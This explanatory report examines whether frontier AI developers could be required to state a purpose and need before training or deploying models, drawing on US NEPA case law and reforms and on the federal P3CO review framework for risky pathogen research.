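# Requiring a Stated Purpose and Need Before Training or Deploying Frontier AI Models

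## What it means to require a stated purpose and need

A purpose-and-need rule requires anyone who proposes a risky project to state in writing, before work goes ahead, what the project should achieve and what problem makes it worth doing. The name comes from environmental review in the United States. *Purpose and Need Statements*, a guide from the Federal Highway Administration, describes the statement as the benchmark for judging a project's alternatives. A similar rule could apply to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. People disagree about whether it would restrain the companies that build these models or only add to their paperwork.

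Most existing rules for frontier models focus on how dangerous a model is. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared nine legal and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026 and found four duties common to all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing the model's risks and taking steps to reduce them. None of these duties concerns what the model is for. The European Union's additional duties for its riskiest class of models are also about danger. Developers must notify the European Commission and keep the models safe and secure, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. California does make developers publish a model's intended uses, but no official can hold up a release because of those uses.

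The pattern held even when the US government briefly explored a stricter approach. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House then considered reviewing such models before release. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a process that would allow models to be released "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme.

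Whether a model is dangerous and whether it is needed are separate questions. A model might pass every safety test and still do only what existing models already do. Another might carry a serious risk and yet be the best available way to find a treatment for a common disease. A rule about danger would allow the first model, and would allow the second if its safeguards were good enough. A purpose-and-need rule could stop the first and might allow the second.

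### The AI terms

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Deployment comes later. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of California's law in the AGORA archive of AI laws, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Internal use, in which the company runs the model itself, for instance to write its own code, can begin well before any customer sees the model. California requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A purpose-and-need rule that started at deployment would not cover training or internal use.

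The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces definitions from the EU's AI Act, defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It defines "intended purpose" as the use a provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, but this definition covers AI systems, the products that people build on top of models. Defining general-purpose models by their breadth suggests that a rule requiring a stated purpose would be hard to apply to them.

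Lawmakers usually identify frontier models by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's threshold for models with "systemic risk" is 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission, and California's law covers models above 10^26. New York aligned its law with California's in March 2026, according to *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Few models exceed these thresholds. CSIS reports that the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

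Compute is a crude measure of risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on how statutes should define the term, calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute also doesn't indicate a model's purpose. It is still useful for a purpose-and-need rule because a developer can estimate it before training begins, so both the company and the regulator can know in advance who has to file a statement.

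### Four strengths of rule

Rules that require a stated purpose and need can vary widely in strength. The differences are easier to see with a proposed bridge than with an AI model.

Suppose a county road department wants to replace an old two-lane bridge with a four-lane one. The old bridge's deck is corroded, and a weight limit keeps fire engines off it. The new bridge's piers would stand in a stretch of river where salmon spawn. The department is the applicant. The reviewer is whoever reads its statement of purpose and need, and may have the power to question or refuse the project.

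The department has to distinguish the need from the purpose. MnDOT's *Purpose and Need Statement*, guidance from Minnesota's transportation department, defines a need as a problem and a purpose as a desired outcome. It accepts "The bridge has substantial condition issues" as a need but rejects "The bridge needs to be replaced" because that is already a solution. The writer must support the need with data such as inspection ratings and load restrictions before writing the purpose in a sentence or two. Here the need is the corrosion and the weight limit, and the purpose is to get all traffic, including fire engines, safely across the river.

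Under a **disclosure duty**, the department publishes its statement and builds the bridge, and nobody can refuse the project because the reasons are poor. The rule can still have some effect, but only through outside pressure. A newspaper or a council member may ask why fire engines require four lanes, and the department may prefer to avoid being asked.

**A duty to compare alternatives.** The department must also describe other ways to meet the need and the harm each would do. It could repair the deck, build a stronger two-lane bridge with fewer piers, or leave things as they are. It may still choose four lanes. The wording of the statement matters much more under this rule because it determines which options are compared. The Interstate Bridge Replacement Program's *IBR Purpose and Need Statement and Community Vision, Critical Objectives, and Values* (2021), a working draft for a large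 bridge project, states that an alternative must address the stated needs to be considered at all in the environmental analysis. If our county department could list "too few lanes" among its needs, the repair and the two-lane bridge would drop out before anyone compared them.

Under an **own-purpose gate**, the project may not start until the reviewer accepts the case for it, but the reviewer takes the department's purpose as given. The reviewer checks whether the four-lane bridge would achieve that purpose and whether something less harmful would achieve it equally well. The second check is an alternatives test. With the purpose as the department wrote it, the reviewer could refuse four lanes, because a strong two-lane bridge would also carry fire engines and would disturb less of the riverbed. A department that expected this would try to write a purpose that only its preferred design could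 meet, such as "to provide four lanes of capacity at this crossing". The gate is therefore only as strong as the reviewer's power to reject such a purpose.

**A gate tested against a public need that the reviewer defines.** Here the reviewer starts with their own view of what the county lacks. Suppose the reviewer concludes that the county needs a fire engine to reach either bank within ten minutes. A second fire station would achieve that without a bridge, so the reviewer can refuse every version of the bridge, even though the department stated its purpose honestly and the bridge would have served that purpose. A public-need gate is much harder to get around by careful drafting, but it also gives the reviewer a decision that the department may think belongs to an elected council.

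The last step is the largest. Before it, the applicant decides what the project is for, and the rule tests how well the applicant has reasoned from that purpose.

### How such a rule could fail

Critics of purpose-and-need rules fear two failures in particular: boilerplate that fits almost any project, and statements so narrow that they exclude reasonable alternatives. "To improve mobility and quality of life in the county" is boilerplate because it fits the four-lane bridge, the repair and a new bus route, and so rules nothing out. MnDOT warns against both failures, describing the first as a statement "so vague as to provide no framework for decision-making". An applicant can use either kind of statement to protect a choice already made, though the narrow one looks more informative.

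Boilerplate is harder to identify in a purpose statement for an AI model. "To help people with a wide range of tasks" would be boilerplate for a bridge or a drug, but it is close to the legal definition of a general-purpose model and may be literally true. A reviewer could not easily tell whether the developer was being evasive or accurate. The better test is probably whether the developer could have said more, for example by naming the tasks that its current model does badly and that the new one should do well.

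The opposite risk is scope creep, in which a review widens to questions it was not set up to decide. A bridge hearing that starts with the effects on salmon may end up debating whether the county should grow or what the contractor pays its welders. MnDOT's guidance limits this by barring a "laundry list" of every social, economic and environmental impact. Under the same guidance, writers should avoid citing "economic development" as a need and name the underlying transportation problem instead. An AI review would have fewer such limits. Jobs, copyright, electricity use and market power all bear on whether the world needs another frontier model, so a requirement to show public need would invite arguments about each. People will also disagree about what counts as scope creep. A translator whose work is disappearing may well think jobs are the main subject. The fairest standard is the reviewer's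 written remit, if the law provides a clear one.

Purpose drift differs from both problems because it happens after the review, when actual use moves beyond the purpose first stated. The bridge opens for local traffic and fire engines, and ten years later a quarry is sending its trucks across. The statement was specific and the review stayed within its bounds, but nobody considered the quarry trucks.

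*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) gives an example of an AI model being repurposed. A university hospital trains a model to predict psychiatric diagnoses from recordings of patients' voices, with the patients' consent and to improve treatment. An insurance company then obtains the model and runs it on people who call its telephone line. European data protection law does not prevent the transfer itself, because the model contains only anonymous data. The older legal term for such changes is function creep, which the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. An AI Now Institute essay quotes this definition and argues that repurposing is normal for algorithmic systems and that people are wrong to treat it as the exception.

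Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would require developers to state a model's purpose before training, and would bind everyone who later uses, modifies or republishes the model to that purpose. This addresses drift directly and would work well for a diagnostic model. It works badly for a frontier model, because an honest statement of its purpose would be broad enough to permit nearly everything. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier leave open how precisely a developer must define the purpose, and whether to do so at training or when the model reaches the market.

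### What would show that a rule constrains

A rule constrains projects if they turn out differently because of it. The evidence can include projects that a reviewer refused, that the applicant redesigned or withdrew, or that nobody proposed.

Refusals are the easiest outcome to count but also the easiest to misread. If ten bridge plans reach the reviewer in a year and all ten pass, the reviewer may be approving everything, or five other departments may have dropped their plans because they saw that they could not make a case under the rule. The public record would be the same either way. Redesigns leave more evidence, since a researcher can compare the plan before and after review, but the review may not have caused the change. A four-lane bridge might have been cut to two lanes because money ran out. Applicants who withdraw seldom have to say why.

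Projects that nobody proposed leave hardly any record, so researchers usually look for them indirectly. They can compare places with and without the rule, track the number of proposals when a government adopts or repeals it, or ask people inside the organizations what they gave up. None of these methods is very reliable, and they are less reliable still for frontier AI because the numbers are small. With perhaps a few dozen qualifying training runs by a handful of companies, a change of one or two runs could be chance.

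Delay should be counted separately from constraint. If a bridge opens two years late and otherwise unchanged, the county has lost two years of use, but the statement of purpose and need has not changed what got built. Constraint alone doesn't prove that a rule is good either, because a reviewer can also refuse a bridge that people needed.

### The case for asking, and the case that nobody can answer

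Supporters start from the principle that anyone who imposes a danger on others owes them a reason. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, would write this principle into law by reversing the burden of proof. High-risk AI would be unlawful until its developer had justified it to a licensing body, and the justification, or a summary of it, would be public. They argue that some harms are too serious to be remedied by compensation afterwards, and that intervening late causes further harm. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT in 2023, users who had come to depend on them suffered distress. Malgieri and Pasquale think the Italian decisions were right but that the questions should have been asked earlier. They also want citizens to have a say in what the technology is for.

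Their proposal supports the principle more than it supports a test of need. It covers listed uses such as hiring and policing, and a developer would mainly have to show that its system is secure, accurate, correctable, appropriate and free of discrimination. The developer would also have to show that its purposes are legitimate, but the main conditions do not include showing that society would miss the system if it did not exist.

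Opponents reply that nobody can say in advance what a general technology will be good for. At a Stanford conference in 1994, the economist Nathan Rosenberg said that the future uses of the telephone, the radio, the laser and the computer were "obviously not obvious" to the people who saw them arrive (Stanford University News Service, *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*). Frontier models look like an extreme case. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes their applications as hard to predict before development and not always knowable even afterwards. On this view, a purpose statement is either a guess or a platitude, and a reviewer with the power to refuse would be blocking benefits that neither the reviewer nor the developer can foresee.

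Supporters of the requirement can also appeal to this uncertainty. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued for safety standards, and possibly licenses, largely because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, both during development and after release. If no one can foresee how a model will be used, its developer cannot promise that the uses will be harmless. The developer is then asking the public for a good deal of trust, because both the risks and the benefits are unknown.

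The force of the opponents' argument depends on how strict the rule is. Stating a purpose means saying what one wants a thing for now, which is far easier than forecasting everything it will turn out to be worth. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the laser, recalled that the patent department at Bell Labs at first refused to patent the idea because light waves had never been important to telephones. Townes could easily have met a disclosure duty. He would probably also have passed an own-purpose gate, since he wanted to amplify light and the device would do it. A public-need gate might have stopped him if the reviewers had been telephone experts.

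## Purpose and need in US environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, provides the longest record of a purpose-and-need rule in practice. It covers the US government's own projects and private projects that need a federal permit or federal money. It requires agencies to compare alternatives but does not block projects based on the results.

### From proposal to decision

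A review begins when an agency plans a "major federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. Such actions include building a highway or approving a dam that someone else will build. According to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025), full environmental impact statements make up about one percent of NEPA analyses. The rest are shorter reviews for projects with smaller effects.

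The House Natural Resources Committee (2025) lists the usual steps for a full environmental impact statement. The agency publishes a notice of intent and asks the public what the review should cover. It issues a draft for at least 45 days of comment, then a final version. After another 30 days, it signs a record of decision.

The purpose and need statement comes early and takes up little of the finished document, but it limits which alternatives the agency studies in detail. The agency must study a reasonable range of alternatives, and an alternative that fails to meet the purpose and need is unreasonable by definition, according to AASHTO's *Defining the Purpose and Need and Determining the Range of Alternatives* (2016), a handbook from the association of state highway officials. Officials usually list many options, screen them against criteria taken from the purpose, and analyze in detail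 only the ones that remain. They briefly explain why an option failed the screening, but they don't have to work out its environmental effects. The handbook calls adopting the statement one of the most consequential decisions in the process.

*Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991), the leading opinion on purpose and need from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, uses the example of a nuclear reactor in Vernon, Vermont. If the reactor's purpose is to supply New England with energy, a reactor in northern New York might do equally well, and the agency should study it. If the purpose is also to create jobs in Vernon, the New York reactor does much worse and may drop out of consideration, although nothing about the region's energy supply or the Vernon reactor's risks has changed.

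In *Defining the Scope of Alternatives in an EIS After Citizens Against Burlington*, Kirsch and Rippy (1991) use a similar example to argue for separating need from purpose. They propose that the need alone should determine the alternatives, and that the agency should have to state it objectively, in this case as the region's lack of electricity. The purpose could be subjective, and would explain why the agency preferred a nuclear plant to other ways of meeting the need. Agencies have often merged the two. An agency that does so can describe the "purpose and need" as supplying electricity while developing the nuclear industry, which rules out every option without a reactor.

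After this analysis, the agency may still choose the most harmful option. The D.C. Circuit explained that Congress made NEPA procedural, so agencies must take a hard look at the environmental effects of a decision, and courts check only that they did. NEPA would not stop an agency from destroying a wetland, for example, if the agency had accurately described the destruction beforehand.

Other laws are stricter, and they often apply to the same project. Under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, the Army Corps of Engineers may let a builder fill a stream or wetland only if no practicable alternative would do less damage to it. Section 4(f) of the Department of Transportation Act protects public parks in much the same way. Both are own-purpose gates, and both can stop a project outright. But AASHTO's handbook explains that an alternative that does not meet the project's purpose generally counts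 as neither "practicable" under the first law nor "prudent" under the second, so a narrow purpose can open these gates too. (US policy on risky pathogen research has used stricter wording, which asks whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question.)

### How narrow a purpose may be

The Toledo case began when Burlington Air Express, a freight airline flying out of a Second World War hangar in Fort Wayne, Indiana, wanted a better hub. It looked at seventeen sites in four states and chose Toledo Express Airport in Ohio, which the local port authority then proposed to expand. The plan needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which studied only two options in depth, approving the expansion and doing nothing. People who lived near the airport or camped in the park beside it sued, arguing that the FAA should also have studied keeping Burlington in Fort Wayne.

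They lost on that point by two votes to one. Clarence Thomas, who joined the Supreme Court later that year, wrote that an agency reviewing someone else's plan should consider the applicant's goals as well as what Congress has told the agency to do. Congress had told the FAA to encourage cargo hubs and to let the market decide their location. More than fifty major companies had left the Toledo area, taking more than seven thousand jobs with them, and the port authority expected the hub to create about a thousand. Thomas described the FAA's goal as launching a hub in Toledo to help the local economy, which no airport in Indiana could do.

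Thomas also set a limit, which AASHTO calls the most commonly cited rule on the subject. An agency may not define its objectives so narrowly that only one of the environmentally benign options within its power would achieve them, because the impact statement would become "a foreordained formality". It also may not define them so broadly that the alternatives are endless. Only one way of achieving the FAA's purpose remained, so it is hard to see how that purpose passed the test. The court answered that the purpose was reasonable in itself, and that other runway layouts and other Toledo airports had failed on cost and engineering.

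James Buckley, the dissenting judge, thought the FAA had let Burlington define the scope of the review. The airline's consultants had compared the sites in a confidential report, which the impact statement did not summarize, and the FAA accepted the company's word that it had no second choice. Yet Burlington had conceded in its comments that it would have preferred to stay in Fort Wayne. Money was a principal obstacle, and in April 1990 Fort Wayne's airport authority was still offering to put together a financial package like Toledo's. Buckley also objected that the FAA counted Toledo's new jobs as a benefit without subtracting the ones Fort Wayne would lose. Burlington's payroll was $8 million in Fort Wayne and would start at $9 million in Toledo, so most of the gain was a transfer between the cities, which the FAA presented as a need by defining the project's purpose around Toledo.

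Kirsch and Rippy also noticed that the impact statement had never named reviving Toledo's economy as a goal, and had mentioned growth only as a beneficial effect. Thomas had therefore supplied the agency's purpose himself, despite insisting that judges must not define it.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, has been less willing to accept the applicant's purpose. In *Van Abbema v. Fornell* (1986), a businessman wanted a permit for a site where trucks could load coal onto barges. The court told the Army Corps to consider other ways of getting coal from the mine to the power company, including ones the applicant could not carry out.

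In *Simmons v. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the court went further and rejected a stated purpose. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to build a dam and reservoir to supply itself and the neighboring Lake of Egypt Water District. The Corps defined the purpose as supplying both users from a single source, which excluded any plan to supply them separately. The Justice Department's brief in a later case, *Alexandria Hist. Restoration and Preservation Comm'n v. Federal Highway Admin*, quotes the court's complaint that the Corps had never "studied whether this single-source idea is the best one". The Corps might well have kept its purpose if it had compared one source with two and given reasons for preferring one.

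In *National Parks Conservation Association v. Bureau of Land Management* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, faulted a federal agency for defining a project's purpose too closely around a company's aims. Kaiser wanted to turn its disused iron mine near Joshua Tree National Park in California into a huge landfill, and needed to swap land with the Bureau to do so. The Bureau's statement gave four purposes. One was to meet Southern California's long-term demand for landfill space. The others were to provide a long-term income, find a profitable use for the mine's leftover rock, and plan the future of the old company town. The court held that these three were Kaiser's own aims. An agency may consider such aims, but here they had narrowed the purpose so much that a landfill anywhere else could not satisfy it. The ruling left the Bureau free to write a broader statement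 and start again, but nobody ever built the landfill.

An agency with good data is much harder to beat in court. The Woodrow Wilson Bridge carried the Washington beltway over the Potomac on six lanes. Its designers had planned for 75,000 vehicles a day, and by the late 1990s it carried about 160,000. The Federal Highway Administration studied doing nothing and seven replacement designs, all with twelve lanes. The city of Alexandria, at the Virginia end, sued. Local preservation groups joined the case and argued for ten lanes. A district judge agreed that ten lanes deserved a full study. A ten-lane bridge could handle 295,000 vehicles a day by the agency's own figures, only about two percent short of the 300,000 expected in 2020.

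The D.C. Circuit reversed the decision in 1999. The daily figure assumed that traffic would flow evenly around the clock, but at rush hour a ten-lane bridge would carry less than half as many vehicles as the agency's preferred design. Federal law already required the agency to design interstate highways for traffic twenty years ahead, so it had not invented the standard for this bridge. Still, the agency met the requirement to consider alternatives with seven options that all had the same number of lanes, even though the opponents were disputing the number of lanes. The government acknowledged in its brief that the agency could not have defined its objective as building a twelve-lane bridge, but the agency lawfully reached the same result by basing the purpose on peak traffic in 2020. A developer could do the same for an AI training run by choosing a performance target that only a larger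 model could reach.

Listing several purposes also helps an agency, because each can be reasonable on its own while an alternative has to meet all of them. In *HonoluluTraffic.com v. Federal Transit Administration* (2014), opponents of Honolulu's elevated railway argued that the statement had been drafted to favor rail. According to JD Supra, the agency listed five purposes, including "high-capacity rapid transit" along a congested corridor and faster service than buses could offer in mixed traffic. The Ninth Circuit found the statement broad enough, even though ordinary buses could not meet the second of those purposes and extra road lanes would have struggled with the first.

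In the most recent major ruling, *Save the Colorado v. Graham* (2026), the Tenth Circuit took the same view. Denver's water utility has two unconnected supply systems, one serving 90 percent of its customers and the other 10 percent. In 2002 it forecast a shortage, and it also worried about relying so heavily on the larger system. Together these concerns pointed strongly toward more storage on the smaller system, so the utility proposed raising that system's Gross Dam by 131 feet. A district court held that the Army Corps had defined the project's purpose too narrowly, and barred the utility from diverting water to fill the enlarged reservoir. The Tenth Circuit reversed that decision in September, holding that the Corps may include several related purposes in its definition. Bolster and Myskow (2026), in *Court Rules in Favor of Feds and Denver Water on Dam Expansion*, reported that the utility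 could now triple the reservoir's storage, despite concern about taking more water from the shrinking Colorado River.

Decisions that reject a purpose as too narrow seem to be rare for a law more than fifty years old. There appears to be no published count of challenges to the purpose statement alone, so a rate is hard to give. The nearest figures cover NEPA cases of every kind. Swartz, in *Recent NEPA Cases (2004)*, counted 26 substantive rulings that year, of which the government won 16. Most of the errors Swartz lists are failures to analyze environmental effects or to carry out a review at all, and none is a badly drawn purpose. On purpose statements, Swartz cites a case that confirmed the agency's "considerable discretion". One year's cases are weak evidence, and they cannot show how many agencies wrote a broader purpose because of *Simmons*.

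### Length and delay

The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, tracks how long the reviews take. According to its newest report, *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), final statements issued in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years from the notice of intent, 28 percent less than in 2020. The underlying data cover 1,903 statements, according to the council's *EIS Timelines Report* (2025). Between 2021 and 2024 the median was 2.4 years, and 39 percent of reviews finished within two years, the deadline Congress set in 2023.

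People who think NEPA is slow usually cite a larger number, the average of about four and a half years reported in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020). That figure includes the time up to the record of decision, a later end point, and an average gives the slowest reviews more weight than a median does. Reviews have become faster, but comparing the two figures would exaggerate the change.

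The documents are also long. The Council on Environmental Quality's *EIS Length Report* (2019) examined the statements for 568 projects and found that drafts had an average of 586 pages and a median of 403, excluding appendices. Since 2023 the law has limited most statements to 150 pages, also excluding appendices.

People disagree about how much this slows construction. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental regulation, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay and that up to 98 percent of decisions avoid a full impact statement. Some of the time may also be useful. The R Street Institute (2021) found that agencies that took longer over their documents did better in court, and that agencies with short timelines, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face a lawsuit. This is only a correlation, since logging in national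 forests may attract lawsuits however long the documents take. None of these figures isolates the effect of the purpose statement. AASHTO warns that disagreements over it can delay a review, but does not estimate by how much.

### Upstream and downstream effects

The purpose statement limits which alternatives an agency must study, but not which effects. NEPA's critics complain most about scope creep in the study of effects. A new railway, for example, may lead to more oil drilling at one end of the line (an upstream effect) and more refining and burning at the other (downstream effects). Opponents say that a review is pointless if it ignores the main thing the railway will cause. Supporters reply that the rail regulator has no authority over wells or refineries, and that a review with no limit on the effects it covers can never be finished.

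The Supreme Court took up this dispute in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The board's impact statement was more than 3,600 pages long but did not examine the drilling and refining in detail. Eagle County, in Colorado, and several environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit agreed that the board should have done more. In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the D.C. Circuit without dissent. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains that the decision limits how far a review must extend to separate but related projects, gives agencies more discretion over their analyses, and narrows what courts may review.

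The ruling set a clear limit on the review but allowed it to treat benefits and harms differently. The railway's main purpose was to carry oil, so its sponsors could cite the oil traffic to justify building it, while the board could leave the effects of producing and burning that oil out of its detailed analysis. A rule that counted both the benefits and the harms of the oil, or neither, would be fairer, though counting both would again raise the problem of how far the review should extend.

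Agencies have already begun to adjust. Waters (2026), in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*, reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission changed one of its analysis requirements and cited the ruling as a reason. Another scope dispute, over whether renewing a hazardous-waste permit in Guam requires a review at all, reached oral argument in October 2026. Xuereb (2026), in *The Price of Speed*, argues that *Seven County* has sped up a wider retreat from NEPA and shifted risk, but accepts that some of the pressure for this retreat came from people who wanted housing and public transport built faster.

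### The law in late 2026

NEPA originally required agencies to discuss alternatives, but only the Council's rules required them to state the purpose and need behind those alternatives. Congress added that requirement to the Act in 2023, as part of a deal to raise the federal debt ceiling. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive 269* lists it among the changes, along with page limits, deadlines and permission for applicants to prepare their own impact statements. That permission departs from an earlier suspicion of applicants' involvement. In the Toledo case, the two violations the D.C. Circuit found were the FAA's letting the port authority pick the consultant who wrote the impact statement and the consultant's failure to declare its interests.

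The Act now calls for a reasonable range of feasible alternatives that "meet the purpose and need of the proposal", wording reproduced in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *SPEED Act NEPA Redlines* (2025). Courts had already tied alternatives to a project's purpose for decades, but a challenger can no longer argue that the link is only agency practice.

In 2025 the Council withdrew its regulations and left each agency to set its own procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* notes that agencies have responded to varying degrees. Agencies must still state a purpose and need because the Act itself required it by then. The government-wide requirement to "rigorously explore" alternatives was in the regulations but not the Act, so it ended when they were withdrawn. The Council's guidance that an option can be reasonable even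 if the applicant dislikes it was an interpretation of those regulations.

Congress changed the law again with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) describes it as the biggest overhaul in decades of how the federal government approves energy and infrastructure. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue, down from years.

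Congress' *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), in the version senators introduced in September, describes the product of a NEPA review as an "informational document" and states that nothing in NEPA "mandates a particular outcome", as courts had long held. *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* (Waters, 2026) explains that the bill would restrict the analysis to effects closely caused by the project itself, and exclude those that are speculative, distant in time or place, or the result of separate projects. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (Institute for Progress, 2026), an analysis by a think tank that favors faster permitting, adds that the bill would write public comment into NEPA and limit litigation.

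### Whether the statement is a formality

There is a fairly strong case that the purpose and need statement is a formality. Agencies often know which project they want before they write the statement. They may adopt the applicant's purpose as their own, and courts seldom object. Even if the analysis finds serious environmental harm, the agency can still approve the project. In the Toledo case, the review compared the airline's plan only with taking no action.

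Defenders of the rule reply that it forces the agency to create a record that other people can use. Buckley, for example, built much of his dissent from the review's paperwork, including Burlington's own comments, its consultants' letter and the FAA's record of decision. The judges in *Simmons* could reject the single-source idea because the Corps had written it down and its files contained no reason for it. Without a statement, the Corps could have offered a reason for the first time in court.

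The record also gives opponents bargaining power, because a flawed review can undo an approval. The Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* points out that courts normally cancel an agency's decision when they find a violation, even though the Act is purely procedural. Denver's utility finished a dam costing at least $600 million but could not fill the reservoir until it won its appeal. In 2004 a court in North Carolina stopped the Navy from buying land for an airfield near a wildlife refuge, partly because the Navy would find it harder to be impartial once it owned the site. Opponents with a plausible lawsuit can often get something even when they don't stop the project. Alexandria's city government settled its claims over the Woodrow Wilson Bridge, which still has twelve lanes, and left the preservation groups to continue alone.

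This is a real constraint, but it has little to do with need. The courts in these cases asked whether the agency had explained itself, and none decided that the country could do without the dam, the landfill or the cargo hub. An agency that loses can usually try again with a better explanation. Meanwhile, opponents gain time and bargaining power, which they can use as easily against a badly needed project as against a pointless one. The Institute for Progress objects to this and wants to keep the review but change what courts may do when it is faulty.

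In *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, written for the environmental law group Earthjustice before the new act passed, Sankar (2026) argues that NEPA becomes virtually impossible to enforce without meaningful remedies in court. Agencies would still have to publish a purpose, and newspapers and legislators could quote it. But if courts could no longer cancel a decision because its stated purpose was contrived, the rule would require little more than disclosure.

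## Justifying risky pathogen research

Environmental review allows a harmful project to go ahead once the agency has described the harm. In 2017 the US government adopted a stricter rule for a small class of experiments on dangerous viruses. Before paying for such an experiment, a funding agency had to send it to reviewers, who asked whether its benefits to society justified its risks and whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question. A purpose-and-need rule for frontier AI would have to cover much the same questions.

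These experiments are dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but could also be used to cause harm. Federal policy reserves the label "dual use research of concern" for work whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, safety or national security, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For example, a study of how a virus escapes a vaccine could help people improve vaccines or defeat them.

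### The bird flu experiments and the funding pause

In 2011 researchers altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals through respiratory droplets. Defenders argued that such "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, help scientists develop vaccines and recognize dangerous strains in nature. Critics worried at first that someone would use the results to make a weapon, and later that an altered virus might escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

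In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, identified 21 affected projects. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, notes that officials soon let some MERS studies resume because their purpose was to develop an animal model of the disease.

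The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra review. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. That December, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, put the guidance into effect through the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework and lifted the pause.

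### Who referred a project and who reviewed it

The framework covered enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. It counts as enhanced if someone has made it more transmissible or more virulent. The framework did not cover viruses found in nature, however deadly, or disease surveillance or routine vaccine production.

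A scientist first applied for a grant as usual, and other scientists judged the proposal's merit. If the agency wanted to fund the project and "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, it had to refer the project to the department. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved in this research, a program officer flagged possible cases and a committee decided which to refer. A departmental group with expertise in science, security, law, ethics and public health then studied the project's risk-benefit analysis and safety plan. The group could recommend funding, funding with changes, or no funding.

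The group could review only projects that the agency referred, and its recommendation did not bind the agency. The agency that wanted to fund the research therefore decided both whether the group would review it and whether to fund it afterward. The framework also applied only to HHS money, so a private company or foundation could fund the same experiment without review under it.

A project had to meet all eight of these criteria:

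1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible, equally efficacious and less risky method could answer the same question.
5. The scientist and the institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
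6. The researchers are likely to communicate the results responsibly and lawfully.
7. The type of funding allows officials to manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

A project can fail the second criterion by being too safe, because the criterion is meant to ensure that research addresses a real threat. This makes it the closest criterion on the list to a test of need. The advisory board had wanted a stricter version that, as Evans points out, required the pathogen to be one that natural processes could produce. The final wording also allowed research on viruses that only a person would make.

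The third criterion is close to the public-need gate in the bridge example, because it counts benefits to society as well as what the scientist hopes to learn. But the framework did not specify how large the benefits had to be or how reviewers should estimate them. The fourth is an alternatives test that takes the scientist's question as given. It is stronger than NEPA's duty to compare alternatives, because a safer method that qualified would count against funding the riskier one, but such a method is difficult to find.

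### "Equally efficacious"

Nicholas Evans, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, argues that almost no experiment would fail the fourth criterion, because changing the method usually changes the question a little too. Suppose a team wants to know which mutations make a particular flu strain spread between mammals. Other researchers could compare strains already found in nature, or study single proteins without a live virus, and learn things just as useful for public health. But they would not learn exactly which mutations make that strain spread, so their methods would not count as alternatives.

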